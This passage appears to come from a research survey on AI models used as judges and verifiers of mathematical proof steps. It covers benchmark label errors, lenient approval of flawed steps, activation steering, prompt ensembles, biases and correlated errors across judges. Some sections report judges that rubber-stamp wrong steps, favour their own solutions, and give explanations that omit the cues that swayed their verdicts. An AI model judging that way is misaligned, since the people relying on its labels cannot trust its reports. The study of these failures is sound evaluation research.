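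Errors and ambiguities in the human labels probably also limit the scores. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 of the easier ProcessBench solutions. Given a reference solution, the model found the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 correct ones. Two years earlier, o1-mini had done about as well without a reference on the two collections these solutions came from. In 9 of its 15 misses, Opus 5.5 was only one step away from the label, a difference one would expect between two careful readers.

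The labels in LeanPRM-Bench are uncertain too. Judged by the official labels, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all mislabelled the same 26 of its 200 proofs. One of the 26 concerns 1,985 different numbers that have no prime factor above 23. Each of the nine primes up to 23 appears in a number's factorization either an even or an odd number of times, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. The fifth step of the proof claims that one can keep removing matching pairs until at most 512 numbers are left, and the official label calls this an unjustified assumption. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step six.

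The fifth step looks sound as written, since any 513 numbers must include two with the same pattern. The sixth step has a gap, because it counts the square roots of the products as if each pair had a different one, but two pairs can have the same product. So Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well have been right, though the test counts them as wrong. Another of the 26 proofs stops before its conclusion. Its last step is incorrect by the test's convention, although nothing in that step is false.

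Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Opus 5 check samples of the steps that their method had marked as mathematical errors. In each of the two most common error classes, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound. Opus 5 can be lenient too, but the researchers attribute most of these cases to correct steps whose formal version had failed. The scores near 80% on this test are therefore a poor guide to how often the judges are actually wrong.

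### Why judges accept wrong steps

Many of the errors that judges miss are unproven claims. Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on several olympiad problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, and on the first it didn't mention the jump from one point to all of them.

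Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found two patterns behind such mistakes. Sometimes a judge repeats the flawed argument word for word and then approves it. At other times it makes up the missing argument and passes the proof as if the solver had written it. The second pattern is understandable, because a model that writes mathematics well can often complete a proof itself, but the label should describe what the solver wrote.

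AI judges find missing steps particularly hard to notice. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. The judges were asked only whether the answer followed, so passing a solution whose missing step is easy to reconstruct was reasonable. The experiment still shows how a loosely worded question can lead to lenient labels. A judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

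Limited mathematical ability is another likely cause. Pandit and colleagues noticed that the better judges were roughly the models that are better at solving very hard problems. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct approved wrong steps without understanding them when a problem was near or beyond its ability, which the paper calls "rubber-stamping". Sometimes the model approved every step and then rejected the final answer. To fix this, Tang, Li and colleagues showed the model a correct solution before it wrote its critiques, then trained it on those critiques. Its average score for finding and correcting errors rose from 37.8 to 45.0, though it saw no reference solution when tested.

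Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model to solve competition problems, and its accuracy on the validation set rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its score as a judge stayed the same on LeanPRM-Bench and fell on the other four tests.

Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about judges weaker than the solver model. They found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than the models had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a model that gets 60% of the steps right in its own solution and then marks every step correct has labelled 60% of them correctly without checking anything.

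### Strictness inside the model

A judge's leniency also depends on its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes at every token. Researchers can measure and change these while the model is running. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, suspected that a judge is already inclined to accept or reject a step before it writes about it. They looked for this inclination in the hidden state at the line break just before the judge's paragraph on that step.

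To find it, they ran a judge 16 times on each of 500 flawed solutions. They kept the solutions that the judge accepted in at least one run and correctly rejected in another. For these solutions, they averaged the hidden states that came before a correct rejection and subtracted the average of those that came before a mistaken acceptance. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that points towards strictness. They computed a second direction, towards leniency, from solutions without errors.

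The researchers then added one of these directions to the hidden state at every line break while the judge assessed new solutions. They tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the MATH part of ProcessBench. At the best setting, the judge accepted 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the strict direction and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions with the lenient direction. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36.

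The judge's written reasoning also changed. One solver had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unmodified judge approved this, but the stricter version recalculated the expression and correctly got x + 59, so the judge had been able to do the arithmetic all along. Zhou and colleagues argue that, in the failures they examined, the written check mostly served to justify a verdict the model had already reached. The experiment supports this reading by showing that the earlier hidden state influences the verdict, but it doesn't prove that the written check never matters.

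Making a judge stricter on every solution also makes it reject more correct work. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that estimates from the judge's hidden states whether a solution is likely to be correct, and used this estimate to choose which way to adjust the judge. They tested this on Hard2Verify with FARE-20B, a model already trained for judging. The share of first errors it located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of correct solutions it passed rose from 76.2% to 81.0%. It still failed to locate most first errors, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to outside users.

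### More reasoning, more votes or better prompts

The simplest remedy is to let the judge reason longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its score at the low setting.

Taking a majority vote among several shorter verdicts helped much less. With 4 to 16 votes per step, gpt-oss-20B at the low setting did hardly better than with one. Voting removes random mistakes but can make a consistent bias worse. If a judge accepts a particular wrong step in 80% of its runs, a majority vote of nine independent runs catches the error only 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tested step judges on simple linear equations, also found that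 majority voting can amplify systematic mistakes.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, eight votes raised the share of correct solutions that FARE-20B accepted on Hard2Verify from 76.2% to 87.3%, but the share of first errors it located stayed at about 28%. On the easier problems of ProcessBench, four votes raised the share of errors Qwen3-8B caught by roughly three to five points. Voting is worth trying when a judge already catches an error in many of its runs, but more votes can't help when it nearly always misses the error.

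Strong judges did better at finding first errors when they had to label every step. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 on this task rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but GPT-4.1's fell from 21.3 to 11.9. Labelling every step doesn't help a judge find the error if it marks almost every step correct.

Naik and colleagues got better results from weak judges by varying the prompt. Their judges decided only whether a whole olympiad proof was correct. With ordinary prompts, small open models were within about 10 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in balanced accuracy. Most of the gap came from leniency. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often.

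Demanding more rigour didn't solve this. One existing prompt that required a strict check of every step nearly eliminated the mistaken acceptances, but it made the models reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27%. The researchers instead had an AI coding agent search for prompts that each looked for a particular kind of flaw. One told the judge to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any repair. This uses the judge's tendency to fill gaps, by making it report what it filled in.

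Their final method makes 12 calls to the judge for each proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised ones, such as a check that every theorem's conditions hold. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three test sets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large models. With the same method, gpt-oss-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning accepted 5%.

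This fits with the poor results for majority voting. Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt 12 times, which did worse than the varied set. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt. The benefit seems to come from asking separate questions whose answers contain different errors. Naik and colleagues chose the prompts using proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gains on their other two test sets are better evidence that the method works on new material.

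It is unclear how much of this would carry over to step labels. A judge can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason, and the final scores wouldn't show it. During the search for prompts, the researchers checked whether the judge had found the right error, but they relied on GPT-5 Mini's explanations of the errors and inspected only 15 of the 140 themselves.

Stricter judging also produces mistakes. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, judges that did well on standard solutions often misjudged valid solutions that took an unusual route. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, reports that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting responses, but one verifier it covers accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

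The same trade-off appears at the research level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares ordinary model judges with an agent that must justify each step and check the outside theorems a proof relies on. On 21 proofs, the ordinary judges missed all the planted flaws, while the agent blocked the invalid steps. But the agent also failed to approve three valid proofs that depended on unstated conventions. One of these proofs inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows those entries to be zero, which would make the step invalid, but a specialist would assume they are positive.

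## Biases from style, source and order, and mistakes that judges share

A judge can also mislabel a step because of things unrelated to the mathematics, such as how the text looks, who supposedly wrote it, or where it appears in the prompt. Most of what researchers know about these biases comes from tasks where a judge reads two complete answers and picks the better one. A judge of steps usually reads a single solution, so only some of these biases can affect it.

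*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) traces the early evidence to a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (not the group behind ProcessBench), which described three biases in judges of chat assistants. The judges favoured answers based on their position in the prompt, their length, and whether the judge had written them. Later papers added many more biases.

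### How to test a judge for bias

To test for a bias, researchers change one feature of the prompt that shouldn't matter, leave the content alone, and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, because a model's output varies from run to run. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on repetition

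Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places and 9% when it received the same prompt again, an excess of 6 percentage points. The researchers call an effect a bias only when the excess is clearly above 5 points.

A study in October 2026 tested seven ordinary language models (two older OpenAI models and five models from 2026) for nine biases. It also tested eight "typed decision models", a new and very cheap kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The answer pairs came from an earlier benchmark, CALM, in which one answer of each pair counts as the better one.

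Five of the nine tests swap the answers or refer to them by name, so they can't run unchanged on a judge that reads one text at a time. The table shows which biases could still affect such a judge and what kind of evidence the rest of this section uses.

| Bias | What differs in the test | Possible with a single text? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The two answers swap places | No | Pairs of whole answers |
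| Length | Padding makes one answer longer | Yes | Pairs of whole answers |
| Formatting | One answer uses markdown, the other plain prose | Yes | Pairs of whole answers |
| Tone | One answer sounds cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | Yes | Pairs of whole answers |
| Citations | One answer cites an invented source | Yes | Pairs of whole answers |
| Claimed author, date or popularity | A label or note makes the claim | Yes, if the prompt contains one | Pairs of whole answers |
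| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning is broken but the result is right | Yes | Pairs of whole answers, and a related test on single solutions |
| Self-preference | The judge or another model wrote the text | Yes | Step labels |

### Order

The order in which judges saw the answers used to be a serious problem. Swapping the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 21 more for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues measured between 1 and 6 per 100 for the five models from 2026.

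In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found an order effect of at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.76 for style. GPT-4o, one of the five, did much better here than in the other test. The two projects used different answer pairs, and order is more likely to change a verdict when the answers are nearly equal in quality. The results disagree about GPT-4o, an old model, but both suggest that order is no longer the main concern with ordinary language models.

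All eight typed decision models still showed an order bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 per 100, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, and their excesses were 8 and 14, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation is responsible. The last possibility matters for step labels because some step judges also reply with a single symbol to save money.

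Order bias can occur when a judge compares two candidate steps, but not when it marks the steps of a single solution. Running the judge on both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias, but takes twice as many calls.

### Length and formatting

Earlier work found that AI judges favour long answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed this bias, choosing the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when it was padded. Padding hardly changed the choices of the 2026 models, so they look unbiased on this test.

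The five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested still have a padding bias, but they now dislike padding instead of preferring it. The standard test, CALM, can't show this because it pads only the worse answer, which a judge that dislikes padding would usually have rejected anyway. When the study also padded the better answer, 10% to 19% of the models' verdicts changed. All five models moved away from the padded text, even though the prompt had told them not to consider length.

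Soumik found that slightly older models differed in their preference for length. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones by 0.12 and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter answer had its ending cut off, the judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they were not judging by length alone.

Either preference could affect step labels. A reasoning model's steps often contain repetition and sanity checks, and a judge biased against padding might mark such a step wrong even though everything in it is true. But length is less relevant to whether a step is correct than to the broader question of which of two answers is better, so the figures above probably overstate the effect on steps.

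Style was the largest bias that Soumik measured, and in most cases the judges preferred markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose. If this bias also affects step labels, it would do the most harm when people use those labels to compare solver models, because models differ a lot in how much they format their work.

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me think about it", which might influence a judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, include a test for what they call superficial reflection. They place such a phrase between two answers and check whether the judge treats the second as a correction of the first. These phrases often come just before a step that someone wants labelled. Researchers could easily add and remove them in a step-level test.

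### Tone, citations and claimed authors

In one of CALM's problems, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. Both answers correctly give $1 for the pen, but the better one explains this plainly and the worse one is full of slang. To test for tone bias, CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite one of the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer carried the emotional tone, the 2026 models chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. However, the two answers in each pair are equally correct and differ only in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily damage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tone from that of lost clarity or coherence. The result shows that judges rely heavily on presentation when they have little else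 to judge by, but not that they would call a correct calculation wrong because it sounded angry.

The effect of citations has also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer slightly more often when the answer cited an invented source, whereas the 2026 models chose the better answer 32 to 39 points less often when it did. This drop may reflect good judgement, since the sources don't exist and some look implausible. Repeating the test with real citations would show whether it does. For mathematical steps, the closest equivalent is a step that relies on a named theorem. A judge should check that the theorem applies, rather than trust or object to the step because of the name.

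Claims about who prefers or wrote an answer have less influence on the newest language models. Telling the 2026 models that most people prefer the worse answer changed 1 to 6 of every 100 verdicts. Attributing the worse answer to a strong current model and the better one to an old, weak model also changed 1 to 6 of every 100. The typed decision models were again less robust. With the claim about majority preference, two of those built on Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 26 and 27, against 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

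Older judge models strongly favoured answers labelled as recent. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of explanations of factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On the explanations, GPT-4o chose a given answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the recent date. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the recent date reached 71 points. A recent date may be a reasonable ground for preferring an explanation of a scientific question, but it is a much weaker one for preferring a short story. The judges also favoured answers attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to other people, language models and unknown authors, in that order.

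Someone who uses a model to label steps can avoid these last biases by leaving the solver model's name, and any note that another judge has already approved the step, out of the judge's prompt. The solver's name should still be recorded in the stored data.

### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

The bias that bears most directly on the purpose of step labels is fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks broken logic because the result is right. In CALM's test, GPT-4-Turbo damages the reasoning of the better answer but leaves its result alone, so a good judge should then prefer the other answer. After accounting for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in 35 of 100 cases. Lukassen and colleagues measured only 2 to 10 in 100 for the 2026 models.

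This result offers limited reassurance. The flawed argument in one of CALM's illustrations is that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits, a cruder mistake than a missing case in an olympiad proof. The judge is also given a sound version of the argument beside the flawed one. The judges that Pandit and colleagues tested were given a single solution with naturally occurring errors, and even the best of them missed about a fifth of the wrong steps.

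Zhou, Huang and colleagues class fallacy oversight as a judgement error, not a bias. They use "bias" only for verdicts that change with something irrelevant while the quality of the answer stays the same. A judge that misses a flaw has misjudged the quality itself, perhaps because it doesn't know enough mathematics. The distinction is useful because hiding an irrelevant cue can fix a bias but won't help a judge that can't follow the argument.

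Some failures that look like fallacy oversight are still biases in their sense. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment, judges who were told that the wrong answer was correct passed more than half of the solutions whose first error they had already located. Lack of knowledge can't explain that change. The experiment is also the closest thing here to a test of how claimed authority affects step judgements, although a judge has some reason to trust an answer key, which is better evidence than a famous name.

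### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to test, because researchers can't change who wrote a text without changing the text. They compare how accurately a judge labels its own solutions and those of other models, using human labels as the standard. Any difference in accuracy may come from self-preference or from differences between the solutions themselves.

Pandit and colleagues had three models judge their own and each other's reasoning steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more readily than Gemini's, though its rates varied less between solvers. This is good evidence that authorship matters, because if Gemini's steps were just easier to follow, GPT-5 should have accepted them more readily than its own. The cause need not be favouritism, since a model may find it easier to follow the kind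 of argument it would write itself. Either way, a comparison of solver models will favour the one that did the judging.

The results on errors are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, which also looks like self-preference, but GPT-5 caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions too, so Gemini's mistakes may just have been subtle. All three judges caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, regardless of which model had written it.

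Zhao and colleagues tested six models as judges of reasoning about sound recordings, comparing each model's score on its own solutions with its score on those of the other five. Only two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own. The other four did worse, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the best judges of the six. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assumptions that lead a model into an error can also keep it from detecting the error later. That is plausible, but strong models probably also make mistakes that are harder for every judge to find. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each judge with the others on the same solutions.

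The proofs collected by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues offer a small hint that Claude Sonnet 5 may have trouble seeing its own mistakes. Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs in the collection, from which LeanPRM-Bench comes. As a judge, it labelled every step correctly in 71.7% of the benchmark's proofs, the lowest score of the four commercial models and well below Claude Opus 5's 80.3%. On Hard2Verify and ProcessBench, which contain other models' work, it did slightly better than Opus 5. The evidence is weak because LeanPRM-Bench contains doubtful labels.

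### Whether the written reasons mention the cue

If judges explained what had influenced them, a reviewer could find biased judgments by reading the explanations. To test whether they do, Marioriyad and colleagues asked each judge for a short reason and counted how often it mentioned the added label.

Most judges almost never mentioned the date in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. On the factual explanations, four of the six never did. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date didn't stop them from relying on it. On the creative texts, Gemma's rate was zero and Qwen's was 5%. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned dates in either set, despite its 71-point preference for the recent date.

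The label naming a supposed author appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's reasons. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasons leave out what influenced the verdicts. On the factual questions, the label shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama by only 6 or 7 points, so most of their reasons concerned verdicts that the label hadn't changed. This explanation works much less well for the absence of dates from the reasons.

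Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test whether a judge's explanation changes even when its verdict doesn't. Their judges compare two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program. The judges see the same pair with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge. The researchers measure how much each explanation differs from the one given without labels, and find that judges often adapt their explanations to the labels.

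In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and cites passages as evidence. It can't edit these notes later, and it must score the summaries from them alone. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to labels. Step judges that must analyse a paragraph before giving a verdict follow a similar order, but their analysis isn't locked. A judge may also lean towards a verdict before it writes anything, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments on strictness.

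These results concern whole answers and mostly older models, but they are a reason for caution when checking step labels by reading the judge's justification. A justification can show that the judge missed a mathematical error, but it is a poor way to find out whether formatting or a claimed source affected the label.

### Why agreement between judges can mislead

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several and keep the labels they agree on. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

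If each judge mislabels 20% of steps and the judges' mistakes are independent, two judges will agree on the wrong label for 4% of steps and on the right label for 64%. About 6% of the labels they agree on are therefore wrong. When three judges all agree, the share falls to about 1.5%.

Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes are on steps that every judge gets wrong. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but about 14% of the labels on which two judges agree are wrong. Requiring a third judge to agree leaves this at about 14%. This removes mistakes that only one or two judges make, but the shared mistakes remain and look reliable because all the judges agree.

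The four commercial judges in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test shared many of their mistakes. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5 mislabelled at least one step in 28.3% of the 200 proofs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 21.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24.7%. If their errors were independent, the number of proofs that all four got wrong would be about

0.283 × 0.197 × 0.217 × 0.247 × 200 ≈ 0.6

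The actual number, in one run of each model, was 26. The models' successes overlapped too. The same kind of multiplication predicts that all four would label 68 proofs perfectly, but they did so for 128.

Much of this overlap would appear even if the judges had nothing in common, because some proofs are harder than others. Suppose the 128 proofs that every judge got right were too easy to get wrong, and that each judge's mistakes fell at random among the other 72. The judges' error rates on those 72 would then range from 55% to 79%, and all four would be wrong on about 13, half of the observed 26. Finer differences in difficulty could explain more of the overlap.

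Some of the 26 also depend on doubtful labels or on conventions. The judges didn't always fail in the same way, either. They split two against two on the proof about 1,985 numbers, so a vote would at least have revealed the disagreement. Three of the four judges are Claude models, so the panel wasn't diverse. The figure of 26 against 0.6 shows that assuming independence would be a serious mistake, but it doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from flaws that the models share.

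Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used judges from more varied sources. They compared two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They collected 5,003 judgements that people had made, each applying one criterion of a marking scheme to an essay, chatbot reply or other text. Most runs took place in September 2026.

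When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales. On essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

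Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people on six of the seven graded sets. This shared "error" may not be a failure of understanding, because the human markers could have followed unwritten customs that the models had no information about. Whatever the cause, a panel of these judges would produce labels that differ from the human ones, and would do so with high confidence.

Shared errors also limit a popular way of saving money, in which a cheap judge labels the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with the cheap language models as the second judge. They chose the confidence thresholds with hindsight, which favoured the method, but the combination still beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated many of the same errors and didn't help much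 either.

The same irrelevant cues can also sway different judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. With the emotional rewrites, the item explained 90% of the variation in whether a language model changed its verdict. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either those items mislead models in general, or the rewrites made the answers worse. Only human judgements of the same texts could settle which.

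### Pairing judges from different families

Developers often try to reduce shared mistakes by combining models from different companies, as Zhao and colleagues did with their Google and Alibaba judges.

The pairing should work best against self-preference. If a Gemini model scores solutions by Gemini models too highly, there is no obvious reason for a judge from another family to do the same. The pairing should help less with proofs that all current models find difficult, or with steps whose missing justification any capable model can supply. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their three language models repeated most of Jev's confident errors, even though the models came from three companies. They also cite earlier research on more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues,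 stronger judges will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. But Rao and Callison-Burch also cite evidence that juries of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias.

Measuring how much two judges' mistakes overlap is better than inferring it from which companies made the judges. Someone with a few hundred steps labelled by humans can take the wrong steps that the first judge accepts and count how many the second catches. A second judge that catches a mediocre share of wrong steps overall may be more useful than one that catches more but misses the same steps as the first.

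A judge trained on a different kind of label may also help. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, partly on step labels from the proof assistant Lean. Over three runs it labelled 29.5% of the 26 shared failures perfectly, compared with 7.7% before this training. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the test's conventions, which its training labels also followed. The trained model also made mistakes on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial judges had labelled perfectly.

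## Verifiers trained on labels from judges, final answers and people

Most step labels become training data for verifiers, which can score new steps much faster than a judge that writes out its reasoning. A verifier learns to predict its training labels, including the wrong ones, so its mistakes depend on whether those labels came from a judge, from people, or from a calculation based on the known final answer.

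### Labels inferred from final answers

Rollout labels require only a solver model and the correct answer to each problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe the procedure behind Math-Shepherd, an early and much-copied dataset of such labels. It cuts a solution off after step t and has a solver model finish it N times from there, with some randomness so that the completions differ. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer:

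c_t = (completions from step t that reach the known answer) / N

Math-Shepherd's hard label marks a step as correct if at least one completion from that step reaches the correct final answer, and as incorrect otherwise. A soft label records the share of completions that reach it.

Take the cos 568° solution again, where paragraph 2 uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and the correct answer is 152. With N = 8, a solver might produce these invented results:

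| Paragraph | Completions that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: gives the period of cosine | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |
| 1: reduces the angle to 208° | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |
| 2: applies the false rule | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 3: answers 28 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

In two of the completions from paragraph 2, the solver corrected the mistake, went back to 208° and found the answer. The hard label therefore marks the false rule as correct and puts the first error one paragraph too late. The soft label gives the false rule a lower score, but it also gives the two sound steps only 0.75.

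This sampling takes a lot of compute. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 completions per step on solutions to 40,000 problems, which took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. OmegaPRM, a method by Luo and colleagues, needs fewer completions because it uses a binary search to find the first error. It samples completions from the middle of a solution that has a wrong answer. If any completion succeeds, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. For a solution of 16 steps with eight completions at each point, this takes about 32 completions instead of 128. However, if the solver recovers just once from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and misses that error.

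OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree so that later searches can reuse them. It prioritises completions that reached a wrong answer from a point where the solver usually succeeds, for the same reason that OpenAI showed its labellers convincing wrong solutions. It ranks each completion partly by α^(1 − c) × β^(length/L), where c is the success rate at the starting point, L is a constant, and α and β are at most 1. This favours short completions from promising starting points. Luo and colleagues used this method to collect more than 1.5 million step labels.

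### What a rollout label measures

The share c_t estimates how likely one particular solver is to reach the answer from a given point. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen group, call a model that predicts this likelihood a value model. They distinguish it from a verifier, which should score whether the step itself is correct. The two scores can differ, since a capable solver may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard.

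More sampling doesn't solve this. Suppose a solver reaches the right answer in 10% of its attempts, whether it continues from a certain wrong step or from a certain correct step of a hard problem. With eight completions, each step has a 57% chance of getting the hard label "correct". With 64 completions, the chance rises to 99.9% for both, so the extra sampling that fixes the correct step's label also makes the wrong step almost certain to be mislabelled.

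Rollout labels commonly place the error too early or too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four solver models with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the solver rarely got right. With a capable Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems the solver usually got right.

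Using a bigger solver doesn't fix the problem either. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, hard rollout labels from seven Qwen models agreed with the human labels in PRM800K on 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

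Zhang and colleagues trained four verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using labels from judges, final answers and people, and tested them on ProcessBench. Two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with hard rollout labels from eight completions per step and the other with labels from the judge Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The third used the public Math-Shepherd data, and the fourth used the human labels in PRM800K.

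In the table, F1 is the balanced F1 averaged over the four collections in ProcessBench. The last two columns give the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier located the first error and the share of correct solutions it passed.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 | GSM8K: located / passed | Omni-MATH: located / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
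| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

On the shared solutions, the judge's labels produced the better verifier overall, but rollout labels produced the better one on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9. Solvers rarely fail on such problems after a correct step, so a failure there is good evidence of an error. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained verifier rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps in its training data had been labelled wrong because the solver couldn't finish the problem.

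The judge-trained verifier is too lenient, even more so than the judge that labelled its data. On Omni-MATH, it located 22.3% of the first errors and passed 95.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 36.6% and 90.9% for the judge. The same happened on GSM8K. One likely reason is that most of its training labels were "correct", so a small model that can't follow a step does best by guessing "correct".

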